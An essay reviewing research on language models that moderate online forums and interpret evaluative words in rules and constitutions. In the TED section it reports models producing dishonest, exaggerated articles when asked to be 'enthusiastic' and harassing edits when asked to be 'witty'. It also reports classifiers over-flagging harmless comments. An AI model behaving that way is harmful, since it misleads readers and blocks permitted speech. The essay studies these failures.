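Suppose someone asks why Sega stopped making game consoles and gets this reply: "The Dreamcast lost too much money, so in 2001 Sega dropped it and started making games for other companies' consoles." The reply is correct, short and unsourced. The question could appear on r/Games or on r/AskHistorians, which accepts topics at least 20 years old.

The sidebar of r/AskHistorians requires answers to be "in-depth and comprehensive" and warns that moderators remove those that aren't. The subreddit's rules, as quoted by History News Network, aim to provide "serious, academic-level answers". The moderators would almost certainly remove the reply because it leaves out Sega's earlier failures and the competition from Sony.

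r/Games has a rule against "off-topic or low-effort content", in the wording that Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give in *MoMoE*. On Snoonet's *#games /r/games* page, the forum's moderators explain that they founded it for people who wanted more detailed discussion than the lighter, joke-filled r/gaming offered. The reply is on topic and informative, so it would probably stay. "lol PS2" would not.

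"In-depth" sets a minimum, while "low-effort" only excludes the worst, so the two forums draw the line in different places.

The standard for an acceptable answer can also vary within a forum. r/AskHistorians has a weekly thread called "Short Answers to Simple Questions", and a dataset on Hugging Face contains one from May 2023. Moderators remove questions from that thread if they are too involved. If someone asked there what year Sega dropped the Dreamcast, a one-line answer might be enough. A model that sees the answer and the forum's rules but not the thread would misjudge it.

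### Rule text, past decisions or training

The simplest way to make a model apply a rule is to put the rule in the prompt. This works for a new forum with no past decisions. Moderators can change the rule in a minute, and members can read the exact wording the model is given.

A prompt can also include past decisions as examples. For instance, a 200-word answer that moderators removed and another that they kept can show the difference between unacceptable and acceptable answers. Moderators can replace an example when they change their minds, but a few examples can't cover every kind of case.

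Training on thousands of decisions can teach a model criteria that nobody has written down. This approach needs a long record of decisions, and the model will also learn the mistakes in that record.

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared all three methods on 15 large forums. For each forum, they took 5,000 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 5,000 that had stayed up. They prompted GPT-4o and two other large models with a comment, the one before it and the forum's rules. They also trained three small open models separately for each forum, using the same prompt and 8,000 of the forum's comments. The table compares GPT-4o with Mistral NeMo, the best of the small models.

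| Forum | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, removed comments caught | Trained Mistral, accuracy | Trained Mistral, removed comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 59% | 25% | 77% | 77% |
| r/Games | 62% | 30% | 75% | 73% |
| r/politics | 74% | 67% | 79% | 74% |
| Average of 15 forums | 66% | 45% | 78% | 78% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate. Given only the rules, GPT-4o missed three quarters of the comments that the r/AskHistorians moderators had removed. Before training, Mistral caught 4% of them with the same prompt, so the difference comes from the training rather than the model or the prompt's wording.

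Adding examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy. When Zhan and colleagues tried two and four examples on the five forums where the large models had done best, it changed by between −1.1 and +1.6 points. Of the other two large models, GPT-4o mini lost 12 points on r/politics with two examples, and Command R+ gained up to 7 points on r/changemyview, a debating forum. But the researchers picked the examples at random and did not try them on r/AskHistorians or r/Games. Borderline examples might help more on a forum whose rule is about quality.

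The trained models removed more acceptable comments than GPT-4o did. One of them removed "Very succinctly stated", a reply on r/changemyview to a comment of more than 300 words. Zhan and colleagues think the writer was joking and the model misclassified the reply as rude. All three large models kept the reply.

This weakness matters more on a real forum, where moderators keep most comments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments break the rules. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar estimate for antisocial comments on popular forums. At the error rates measured on r/AskHistorians, the trained Mistral would catch 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 220 others. GPT-4o would catch 13 and wrongly flag about 66. In both cases, roughly six flags in seven would be wrong. Neither model should remove comments unsupervised, but a moderator with time to check about 260 flags would find far more violations with Mistral.

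The models in this comparison are from 2024. Today's leading models may apply a written rule much better, but they will still lack any information the rule leaves out.

### Combining models from several forums

A new forum has no moderation decisions to train a model on, so MoMoE ("mixture of moderation experts") uses models trained on other forums. Goyal and colleagues trained a small model on each of seven forums, including r/AskHistorians and r/Games. When a comment arrives from a new forum, another program estimates which of the seven it most resembles. The models for the closest matches vote on whether to remove the comment, and GPT-4o turns the record of the votes into a short explanation for the moderators.

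A second version has five models, each trained on one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam. The removal records didn't include which rule a comment had broken, so the researchers had GPT-4o guess, and it was right in 87% of the 140 cases they checked. They put the "in-depth" rule of r/AskHistorians and the "low-effort" rule of r/Games into the same category. The model for that category therefore learned from decisions based on two different standards, and the Sega reply would violate only one of them.

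On 30 forums that neither version of MoMoE had seen, the best F1 score was 0.72 for the forum models and 0.67 for the violation models. GPT-4o scored 0.52, and a standard toxicity detector scored 0.38. These scores make MoMoE look better than it is, because a program that removed every comment would score 0.67 if half of the test comments had been removed, as the paper implies.

The results look different when the systems are compared by accuracy. Goyal and colleagues report how many removals each system caught and how many of its flags were right. For MoMoE, they report this only with Llama 3.1 8B, which did slightly worse than Mistral. These figures imply accuracies of about 65% for both the forum models and GPT-4o, and about 55% for the violation models, which is barely better than guessing. The forum models caught more removals than GPT-4o but had more false positives.

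The Llama forum models' scores also varied between forums, with 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a game forum, but as low as 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton. Before using such models, a forum should test them on a few hundred of its own decisions.

The explanations deserve some caution too. The researchers checked 120 of them, and all matched the record of votes. But the record shows only which models voted for removal and how much weight each had, not why they voted that way. GPT-4o also guesses which words in the comment caused the decision.

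### The criteria that moderators apply

If training teaches a model unwritten criteria, one would like to know what they are. Kim and colleagues extracted them with a classifier that can score single phrases. During training, the program cuts each comment into two parts at random. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question". The classifier scores each part without seeing the other, and the sum has to predict whether moderators removed the comment:

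P(removed) = softmax( score(part 1) + score(part 2) )

Softmax turns the scores into a probability. Because the classifier has learned to score fragments, researchers can later give it a phrase on its own and get the probability that moderators would remove a comment containing it. Kim and colleagues trained one classifier per forum and ran the same list of phrases through 60 classifiers. The resulting table shows how different forums treat each phrase. For example, the removal probability for "holy shit" is 0.78 in r/Games and 0.51 in r/politics.

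To check that short phrases carry enough information to predict removals, the researchers averaged the scores of all the three-word stretches in each comment. This average ranked a removed comment above a kept one 83% of the time, compared with 90% for a classifier given the whole comment. The table therefore captures much, but not all, of the information a trained model uses.

In r/Games, the names of some games and companies had unusually high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, presumably because they thought it added nothing to the discussion. No written rule forbids such criticism. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored high, which suggests that r/Games enforces its off-topic rule more strictly than other forums do. In r/fantasyfootball, the phrase "should I use" was associated with removal,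 probably because a rule there bans separate threads about one's own team.

Some of the phrases may reflect when the comments were posted rather than what moderators objected to. The removed comments came from May 2016 to March 2017, but most of the kept ones came from October and November 2016. A game that people discussed mainly in February 2017 would therefore appear mostly in removed comments, even if moderators had nothing against it. Taking both kinds of comment from the same weeks would solve this.

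Adding the official rules to the prompt did not improve ChatGPT's average F1, which was 0.70 with only the forum's name and 0.68 with the rules. In r/Games, however, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.70 with the rules, compared with 0.85 for a trained classifier. The averages don't isolate the effect of the rules because the question also changed, from whether moderators would delete the comment to whether the rules prohibited it.

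Similar rules don't guarantee similar enforcement. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one forum did better on another if the two forums' written rules were similar. Only 2 of 45 tests showed a significant link, about as many as chance would produce. But each test compared just 14 forums, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

### How often moderators disagree

These studies count a model as wrong whenever it differs from the moderators, but moderators also disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation records from 24 forums, mostly political or controversial ones. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automatic, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of 4.3 million actions. Since every disputed comment involves at least two actions,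 disputed comments make up a smaller share of all comments, at most about 8%.

In many of these disputes, a moderator was correcting a crude program. Reddit's AutoModerator removes comments that contain listed words, and moderators then restore some of them. It removed one comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", which was on a list for a banned topic. Some political forums had "insane" and "idiot" on their lists, so AutoModerator removed the comment "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed such removals. The study's figures on bots are hard to reconcile. It reports that 46% of disputed actions were in cases that involved a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person.

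When two moderators disagreed, the one who overruled the other had served 51 days longer on average. Some disagreement may therefore come from newer moderators who are still learning the forum's standard.

Alipour and colleagues then gave language models the forum's name, description and rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. They treated the last action on record as the correct answer. The table shows macro-F1 scores, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

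| Model | Undisputed, only people involved | Disputed between people | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than guessing on comments that divided the moderators. A classifier trained on the forums' decisions also did worse on these comments. For example, it estimated only about a 7% chance of removal for "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", which moderators eventually removed even though nothing in it seems to break a rule.

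A perfect model would judge every undisputed comment correctly and guess on the disputed ones, so it would be right 93% of the time if one in seven comments were disputed, and 96% of the time if 8% were. The models in the table scored only about 0.6 even on undisputed comments, so recorded disagreement explains little of their failure. Missing context probably explains more. Almost 40% of the comments were in the records because moderators had acted on the whole thread, and a model given only one comment has no way to detect that.

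The true ceiling is lower than 93%, because "undisputed" often means that only one moderator looked. A forum can measure its own ceiling by having two moderators judge the same comments separately. Suppose they agree on 80% of them. If all the disagreement comes from comments that are a toss-up, and the other comments are clear to everyone, no model can expect to match a moderator more than 80% of the time. If every comment is equally uncertain, each moderator takes the more common view with a probability p that satisfies

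p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p ≈ 0.89. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 80% and 89%. A model that scores 95% against one moderator's decisions on such a forum has probably learned that moderator's habits, or has seen the answers.

### Learning standards of quality from votes

Removed comments show only what a forum won't tolerate. To learn what its members consider good, a model needs evidence about the comments that stay. According to Reddit's site-wide policy, moderators shape a community's culture explicitly through rules, and members shape it implicitly through votes.

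*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on these votes. The researchers collected 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 forums about politics, gender, finance, science and history. Both comments in a pair answered the same question, and one had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers used a pair only if the more popular comment was also the later one.

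They put the forum's name in front of each question and first trained Llama 2 7B to write the preferred answers. Then they used direct preference optimization, a common way of training on preferences, which reduces this penalty:

−log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, given the forum's name and the question, and p₀ is that probability before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a preference affects the model. The penalty falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Because the input includes the forum's name, the model can learn to make blunt answers more likely in one forum and gentle answers more likely in another.

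GPT-4 then judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given forum. It preferred the new model's answers to those of a model trained on the same votes without forum names in 55% of comparisons on gender, 56% on science, 57% on finance, 60% on politics and 62% on history. When the researchers gave the new model a random forum's name instead of the right one, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with its normal answers, so it had learned something specific to each forum.

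People also preferred the new model, but less clearly. In 717 judgements on eight forums, they chose its answer 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was large for r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%), but results for the history forums were mixed. Many of the judges were not members, and 42% had not used the forum even occasionally. They were guessing how others would vote, so an answer that exaggerated a forum's style might have impressed them more than it would have impressed members.

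Knowing the forum's name helped less in a test on real votes. Kumar and colleagues trained another model to predict which of two actual comments had received more upvotes. Without the name, it was right 63% to 66% of the time, and adding the name raised this by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Either most of what earns upvotes is the same across forums, or the question already shows which forum it comes from.

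Upvotes are also weak evidence of what a community considers good. People upvote jokes and opinions they share, and visitors can vote too. The sidebar of r/AskHistorians asks members to upvote "informative, well sourced answers", which suggests that they don't always do so. The vote total also hides disagreement, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats the whole forum as having one preference.

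The data filtering also causes a problem for standards of depth. It removed every pair in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, and it left out deleted comments. The model would therefore never be trained on a pair that ranks a ten-paragraph answer above the one-sentence Sega reply, which is the comparison that would best teach it what "in-depth" means on r/AskHistorians. For such a forum, moderators' removals and answers that experienced members have praised are probably better training material than votes.

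### How the failures show

A model may enforce a general idea of civility instead of the forum's rules. GPT-4o's results suggest this, since it caught 67% of the removed comments on r/politics, where most of the rules concern hostility, but only 25% on r/AskHistorians. An overall score can hide the problem. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which are unwelcome nearly everywhere. A moderator can check for the problem by testing the model on polite but shallow comments and rude but thorough ones. If it keeps all the polite comments and removes all the rude ones, it is not applying the rule about quality.

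Standards of civility vary between forums. Kim and colleagues grouped insulting phrases by how different forums treat them. Direct insults to someone's intelligence scored high for removal on average (0.84), but unsolicited personal advice scored only 0.57, and much lower in one of the forums they compared, probably because people go there for advice. Over-flagging reclaimed slurs is another case where a general standard overrides a local one.

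A trained model can fail in the opposite way, by copying the moderators too faithfully. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticizing anyone. Of the 60 forum classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. In 16% of forums, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word. The researchers had balanced the data so that half of all comments were removed ones, so on a forum that removes 5% of its comments, a 90% removal rate in the data corresponds to about a third. Still, a model that removes every mention of moderators would prevent members from asking them for help.

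The same could happen to the Sega reply, which criticizes nobody. A model trained on r/Games might penalize it for naming a game company. To test for this, a moderator can change one detail at a time, such as the company's name or the target of a complaint, and see whether the model's decision changes. Training only on decisions that a person made or confirmed also helps. Otherwise the model may learn from AutoModerator's word list that "insane" is always an insult.

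A trained model also misses changes in a community's norms after its training. Zhan and colleagues warn of this, but their test couldn't detect it because the training and test comments came from the same months. In Kim and colleagues' table, "Trump" has a score of 1.00 in r/Games, which may reflect the 2016 election year more than the forum today.

Norms can shift without a new rule. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, modelled the words people use in 112 growing forums. Their predictions were best when they assumed that people mix the forum's language with that of forums they used before, but only modestly better than when they assumed that everyone fully adopts the forum's language. Newcomers therefore seem to adapt to a forum much more than they change it. However, the study measured vocabulary rather than standards, which a forum's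 moderators can change suddenly.

The model can change as well. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 56% of removed comments, and the August version caught 45% with the same comments and rules. A moderator can tell the two kinds of change apart by testing the model every month on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones. If the score on the old cases drops, the model has changed. If only the score on the new cases drops, the forum's standard or its topics have changed, and the rule text or the training data needs updating.

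### Whether a model should adopt a community's standards

Some communities have bad standards, and a model that learns them may make them worse. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. A model that writes what a forum already likes could pick up its stereotypes, reinforce an echo chamber and alienate members who disagree with the majority. They propose combining training on community preferences with safeguards, such as presenting several views and telling users how the model adapts to them, but they did not test any of these safeguards.

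One reply to the objection is that a model without local standards applies the standards of whoever dominated its training, so it isn't neutral either. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that language models lean liberal and reflect men's voices more than women's, and suggest this is why the forum's name helped most on r/Conservative and r/AskWomen. The reply shows that the general standard also needs a justification, but not that the local one is better.

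People can also leave a forum whose standards they dislike, as the founders of r/Games did when they left r/gaming because of its jokes. Reddit accepts in its policy that users may find some communities offensive, but it sets limits for all of them, including a ban on using a community "as a weapon". A model could likewise apply local standards only within general limits. This works well for words such as "in-depth" and "low-effort", since a strict rule about depth harms nobody outside the forum. It helps less with a forum that regularly insults outsiders, because someone still has to decide where the general limits are.

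Leaving also doesn't help members who want to stay and change the standard. A model that enforces last year's decisions on every comment may remove the arguments and borderline posts through which members would have changed the standard. Alipour and colleagues see disputes between moderators as partly a way of setting norms, and recommend sending disputed cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. A model could support this by flagging comments it predicts moderators will disagree about and leaving the decision to them.

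Much of the objection concerns models that write in a community's voice. A model can use the fact that a forum treats "soft" as an insult when it summarises or moderates comments, without calling anyone soft itself. Moderation requires applying the forum's standard, but when a model answers a member's question about health or money, there is good reason to put accuracy before what the forum would upvote.

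## Evaluative words in instructions and guidelines

When Jones and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to write enthusiastic articles, the results were more dishonest than its ordinary articles 97% of the time. One presented water vapour in the Martian atmosphere as a mind-boggling new discovery by the James Webb Space Telescope, although astronomers had known about it for decades. The effect of an evaluative word in a prompt or rule depends on its operational meaning, which is how the word changes what the model writes, rather than on the definition the model would give.

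### The Thesaurus Error Detector

Jones and colleagues built the Thesaurus Error Detector (TED) to search for such side effects systematically. TED first has the model write an article with "enthusiastic" in the prompt. It then takes the same prompt without the word and calculates how the prompt would have to change to produce the enthusiastic article. A model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, so TED can calculate a gradient:

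vector(w) = gradient of log P(text written with w | prompt without w)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the numbers for the prompt's first word would most increase the probability of the enthusiastic article. TED averages the gradient over 100 prompts so that the result reflects the word and not the topic of one article.

Two words with similar vectors change the output in similar ways, regardless of their dictionary definitions. For Llama 3, TED classified a pair of words as similar if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.98, and as opposed if it was below −0.5.

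Jones and colleagues then asked three crowd workers, from a pool of ten, about each pair of words that the model treated as similar or opposed. The workers said whether they would expect a request for one quality to produce more of the other. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all three workers agreed, and looked for cases where these judgments contradicted the model's vectors.

A clash causes an unexpected side effect when the model treats two words as similar but people don't, as with "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". It causes an inadequate update when people treat two words as similar but the model doesn't, for example if asking for a "thorough" report doesn't make it more detailed.

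Finally, the model writes texts for 100 prompts, with and without the word in the instructions, and GPT-4 judges which text in each pair is, for example, more dishonest. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the predicted change appears. The table shows how many of Llama 3's predicted side effects had a success rate of at least 90%. The baseline uses word pairs that people consider mismatched, chosen without the vectors.

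| Task | Source of expectations | TED | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Language model | 23% | 0% |
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Crowd workers | 57% | 7% |
| Writing articles, letters and reports | Language model | 40% | 7% |
| Writing articles, letters and reports | Crowd workers | 57% | 10% |

(The paper's introduction gives the 23% for the writing task, but its results show that the figure is for the editing task.) Inadequate updates were rarer and harder to predict. Mistral 7B also had side effects. When it edited answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" 78% of the time.

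These percentages count comparisons, so the 97% for "enthusiastic" means that the enthusiastic text was nearly always the more dishonest of the two. A little exaggeration would be enough for that. GPT-4's verdicts seem reliable in clear cases. Three people checked 200 examples and agreed unanimously on three quarters of them, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those. Both models tested are small and now old, so a current model may have quite different side effects. The researchers suggest replacing a word that causes trouble, for instance by using "energetic" instead of "enthusiastic".

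Crowd workers supply general expectations about a word like "honest", but a forum's members may have different ones. Suppose people on a writing forum who ask for "honest" feedback expect it to hurt. If a model's honest feedback is also harsher, a crowd worker might call the harshness a side effect, while members would complain if the feedback were gentle.

Members can easily replace the crowd workers. Suppose a forum's prompt contains five evaluative words, and the moderators list 20 qualities that might come with each, such as "harsher", "longer" or "less accurate". That makes 100 pairs of a word and a quality. If three members each spend ten seconds on every pair, each needs about 17 minutes. The model then answers some old requests with and without each word in the prompt, and members compare the two versions without knowing which is which. This shortcut doesn't use gradients, so it also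 works for models whose weights are secret.

### Value words in developers' own documents

Side effects matter more when developers use evaluative words to train a model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. One principle asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Developers then train a model on the revised answers, and afterwards on a model's judgements of which of two answers fits a principle better. The principle doesn't define "wise", so the judging model's interpretation of the word shapes the new model. Similarly, if a principle asks for enthusiasm and the judging model favours exaggerated answers, training will reward exaggeration.

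Both Anthropic and OpenAI have explained how they want models to read evaluative words. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense unless otherwise specified. Where the document is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole most coherent, given the reasons in the document and Anthropic's broader intentions.

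OpenAI relies more on explicit rulings in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It calls "be honest" a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI therefore adds lists of considerations for unclear cases and short examples of borderline cases, most of them with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI also settles some conflicts between value words, for example by saying that a model should be warm but should not tell white lies.

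The October 2025 version of the Spec advised models to handle unclear requests by considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and by asking where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The ordinary meaning of "good" is a sensible default for a document that has to serve everybody, but a community that wants a local meaning has to ask for it. OpenAI's rules allow this. Users can change a model's tone implicitly, for example by writing in slang, but they can change its standards of truthfulness only by an explicit instruction. Members of a hockey forum could therefore get a model to call a good save "filthy" just by talking that way, but it still shouldn't praise a bad save.

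### How far models agree about a rule

If any good reader can find the ordinary meaning of "harmful", different models should apply the word in the same way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether answers in real ChatGPT conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations.

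The judges agree more than those figures suggest, because a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If each of five judges departed from the common view at random in 13% of cases, they would be unanimous only about half of the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). To match the figure for the rule about humanity's benefit, though, each judge would have to depart from the common view in nearly a third of cases, so that rule gives judges very little guidance.

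The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(verdict) × log₂ P(verdict)

Here P(verdict) is the share of judges who gave that verdict. D is 0 if all the judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 1 if they split evenly.

Lawyers have long had ways of limiting such disagreement, and He and colleagues tried two of them. One is to tell judges how to interpret a rule. A narrow reading of "harm" might cover only physical injury, while a broad one includes hurt feelings and a damaged reputation. Without such instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. But most leaned towards narrow ones for a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, so a rule-writer can't assume either kind of reading. The researchers gave the models 12 different reading instructions, one at a time, for the five rules that had divided them most. For each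 rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement for some rules, but only a few did for others.

The other way is to rewrite the rule. The researchers had a small model propose new wordings, prompted a larger model to read each one in the 12 ways, and kept the wordings whose readings differed least. Entropy fell close to zero, for example from 0.265 for "must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" to 0.027 for "must not promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

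The change in the rule probably explains the improvement. A bread recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so judges can disagree about whether it complies with the old rule, but it plainly complies with the new one. A rule has an entropy of zero if every answer breaks it or none does. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author wanted. Anyone who rewrites "low-effort" to make models agree should therefore also check the new verdicts against members' judgements.

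Disagreement can also have causes other than an unclear word. In its analysis of OpenAI's Model Spec, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) separates unclear principles from contradictions between principles, which no reading of either could resolve. It also found cases in which OpenAI's models responded very differently and every response complied, because the Spec left them a choice.

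A model doesn't always reach the same verdict when it judges the same items twice. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), models applied principles that a program had derived from preference data. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. The paper concludes that what a set of principles means in practice depends on the model that reads it. But when one model judged the same items again, its verdicts matched its earlier ones only about 80% of the time. Changing the model therefore added about 8 percentage points to the existing 20 points of disagreement.

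### Sensitivity to wording

A model's verdict can also change when only the wording of the question changes. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took prompts that researchers use to have models grade text and had Claude 3 Opus rephrase each one four times. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, then graded the same items with all five wordings.

Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt had an agreement of 0.89, measured by Fleiss' kappa. When the prompt was worded differently, kappa averaged 0.40 across the tasks and models in the main results, although the text of the paper gives 0.24. It was 0.39 for whether a reply in a conversation was "interesting". Agreement was higher on questions about facts, reaching 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence. Ten people who graded with the same wordings agreed more, at 0.63 to 0.80 depending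 on the statistic.

Some of the rewordings changed the question, though. For example, the question of whether a response was "understandable" became whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. People rated the pairs of prompts at 76 out of 100 for equivalence, which is high but leaves room for such differences. Perhaps the models responded to a distinction that the human graders ignored. Either way, someone who replaces "good" with "high-quality" in a rule may change the standard without intending to.

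Subasic and colleagues recommend grading each item with several wordings and keeping an answer only if more than half of them produce it. On three datasets, these answers correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompt alone. The comparison favors the method because it leaves out items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When models graded on a scale, 41% of items had no majority. Using five wordings also takes five times as many model calls, but the researchers trained a small program to predict which items need them, which cut the average to about two calls per item.

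### Measuring the ambiguity of a rule with people

These experiments compare models with models. A forum's moderators will want to know whether members understand a rule in the same way. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, proposed a score for this called DELTA. People read a policy and a concrete case and answer two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Someone who answers yes and no counts as 1, someone who answers no and yes counts as 0, and anyone else counts as 0.5. If m is the average over all the people, the disagreement on that case is

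d = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The DELTA score is the average of d over all cases. Suppose ten members consider whether a rule against low-effort posts permits a one-line answer, and six say it does and four say it doesn't. Then m is 0.6 and d is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If nine of the ten had agreed, d would be 0.36.

The score, d, can be high because members hold opposite views or because none of them can tell what the rule means. Five members firmly on each side give a d of 1, and so do ten who are all undecided. The formula splits into one part for each person's own uncertainty and another for the differences between people. This separates the two situations, which probably need different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite work by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced individual uncertainty and discussion reduced disagreement between people. A clearer rule will help undecided members,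 but if members hold firm and opposite views, somebody has to choose between those views.

To test whether language models could replace human raters, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a precise legal test, and scored them on 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 human raters, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Simulated raters ranked the policies somewhat as people did, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was matched the human ranking much less well. A correlation of this size on one topic is too weak to justify replacing community members, but simulated raters could help find cases worth showing them. DELTA scores depend on the chosen cases and people, so a forum can use them to compare two drafts of its own rule, but not to compare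 its rule with that of a forum that used different cases.

### Very detailed definitions

A rule-writer could also try to settle every doubtful case in advance. In May 2026, Berlin and Swanda tested this for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work for Cisco, which sells software for moderating AI systems. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, a decision procedure, exceptions and worked examples. To write it, they gave drafts to models from different companies, looked for conversations on which the models disagreed, and added a ruling for each gap they found.

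With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether someone intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 ChatGPT conversations. With the long definition, they disagreed in only 0.4 per 1,000, the largest improvement. On whether a conversation contained hate speech, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a change well within the margin of error.

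Much of the improvement came from exceptions, such as one for fiction with no real target. Exceptions make agreement easier simply by reducing how much gets flagged, because two models that flag almost nothing will rarely disagree. In one sample, as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the long definition. Definitions clearly changed the models' decisions in this experiment, whereas in the audit of reclaimed slurs they changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The experiment doesn't show that people outside Cisco would agree with those decisions.

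The models also followed the document more uniformly than people did. On 392 test prompts, three human annotators failed to agree unanimously about intent to commit non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models. Some annotators filed a case under a neighbouring category, and others reacted to alarming words without working through the procedure. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, also over-flagged in 93% of its disagreements with Opus, usually because it reacted to a harmful keyword and did not apply the exception.

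In most of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda examined, each model cited a real provision of the document, but a different one. Berlin and Swanda had tried to prevent this by stating how cautious the reader should be, using the words "HIGH" or "MODERATE", but the models understood these words differently too. The three hundred lines of definition still relied on evaluative words that needed defining.

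### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that removing disagreement about what a word means can do harm. Ambiguity collapse happens when a word has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT which books these were, leaving the chatbot to decide what the phrase covered.

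The argument doesn't apply to a word with one correct reading in its context. When a model reads "soft" as an insult in r/sports, it isn't reducing several accepted readings to one. It would be if it settled on one reading of "low-effort" in a forum where half the members think a short correct answer is fine and the other half don't.

People and institutions also pick one reading all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A model applies its choice to a huge number of cases. Its users often take the answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. And a court's or medical board's reading, unlike a model's, has known authors and procedures, so people can appeal against it.

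Relying on a model to interpret an evaluative word can harm the person who asks, the answer or the language itself. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants visited schools and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. With a ranking, they could skip the question of what "best" meant to them. A model that names the "most qualified" applicant for a job lets an employer skip the same kind of question, and may replace the employer's standards with its own while seeming neutral. If many people reuse its answers, other interpretations of the word may disappear.

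OpenAI argues for fixing one reading. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the limits should be, and the model would decide everything. A written ruling lets users predict what the model will do and point to the text when it surprises them. The company thinks more intelligent models will still need such rulings, because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It also thinks ambiguity does more harm as models do more on their own. Luxi He and colleagues add that vague laws are tolerable partly because courts and agencies interpret them, while no such institutions exist for a model's vague principles.

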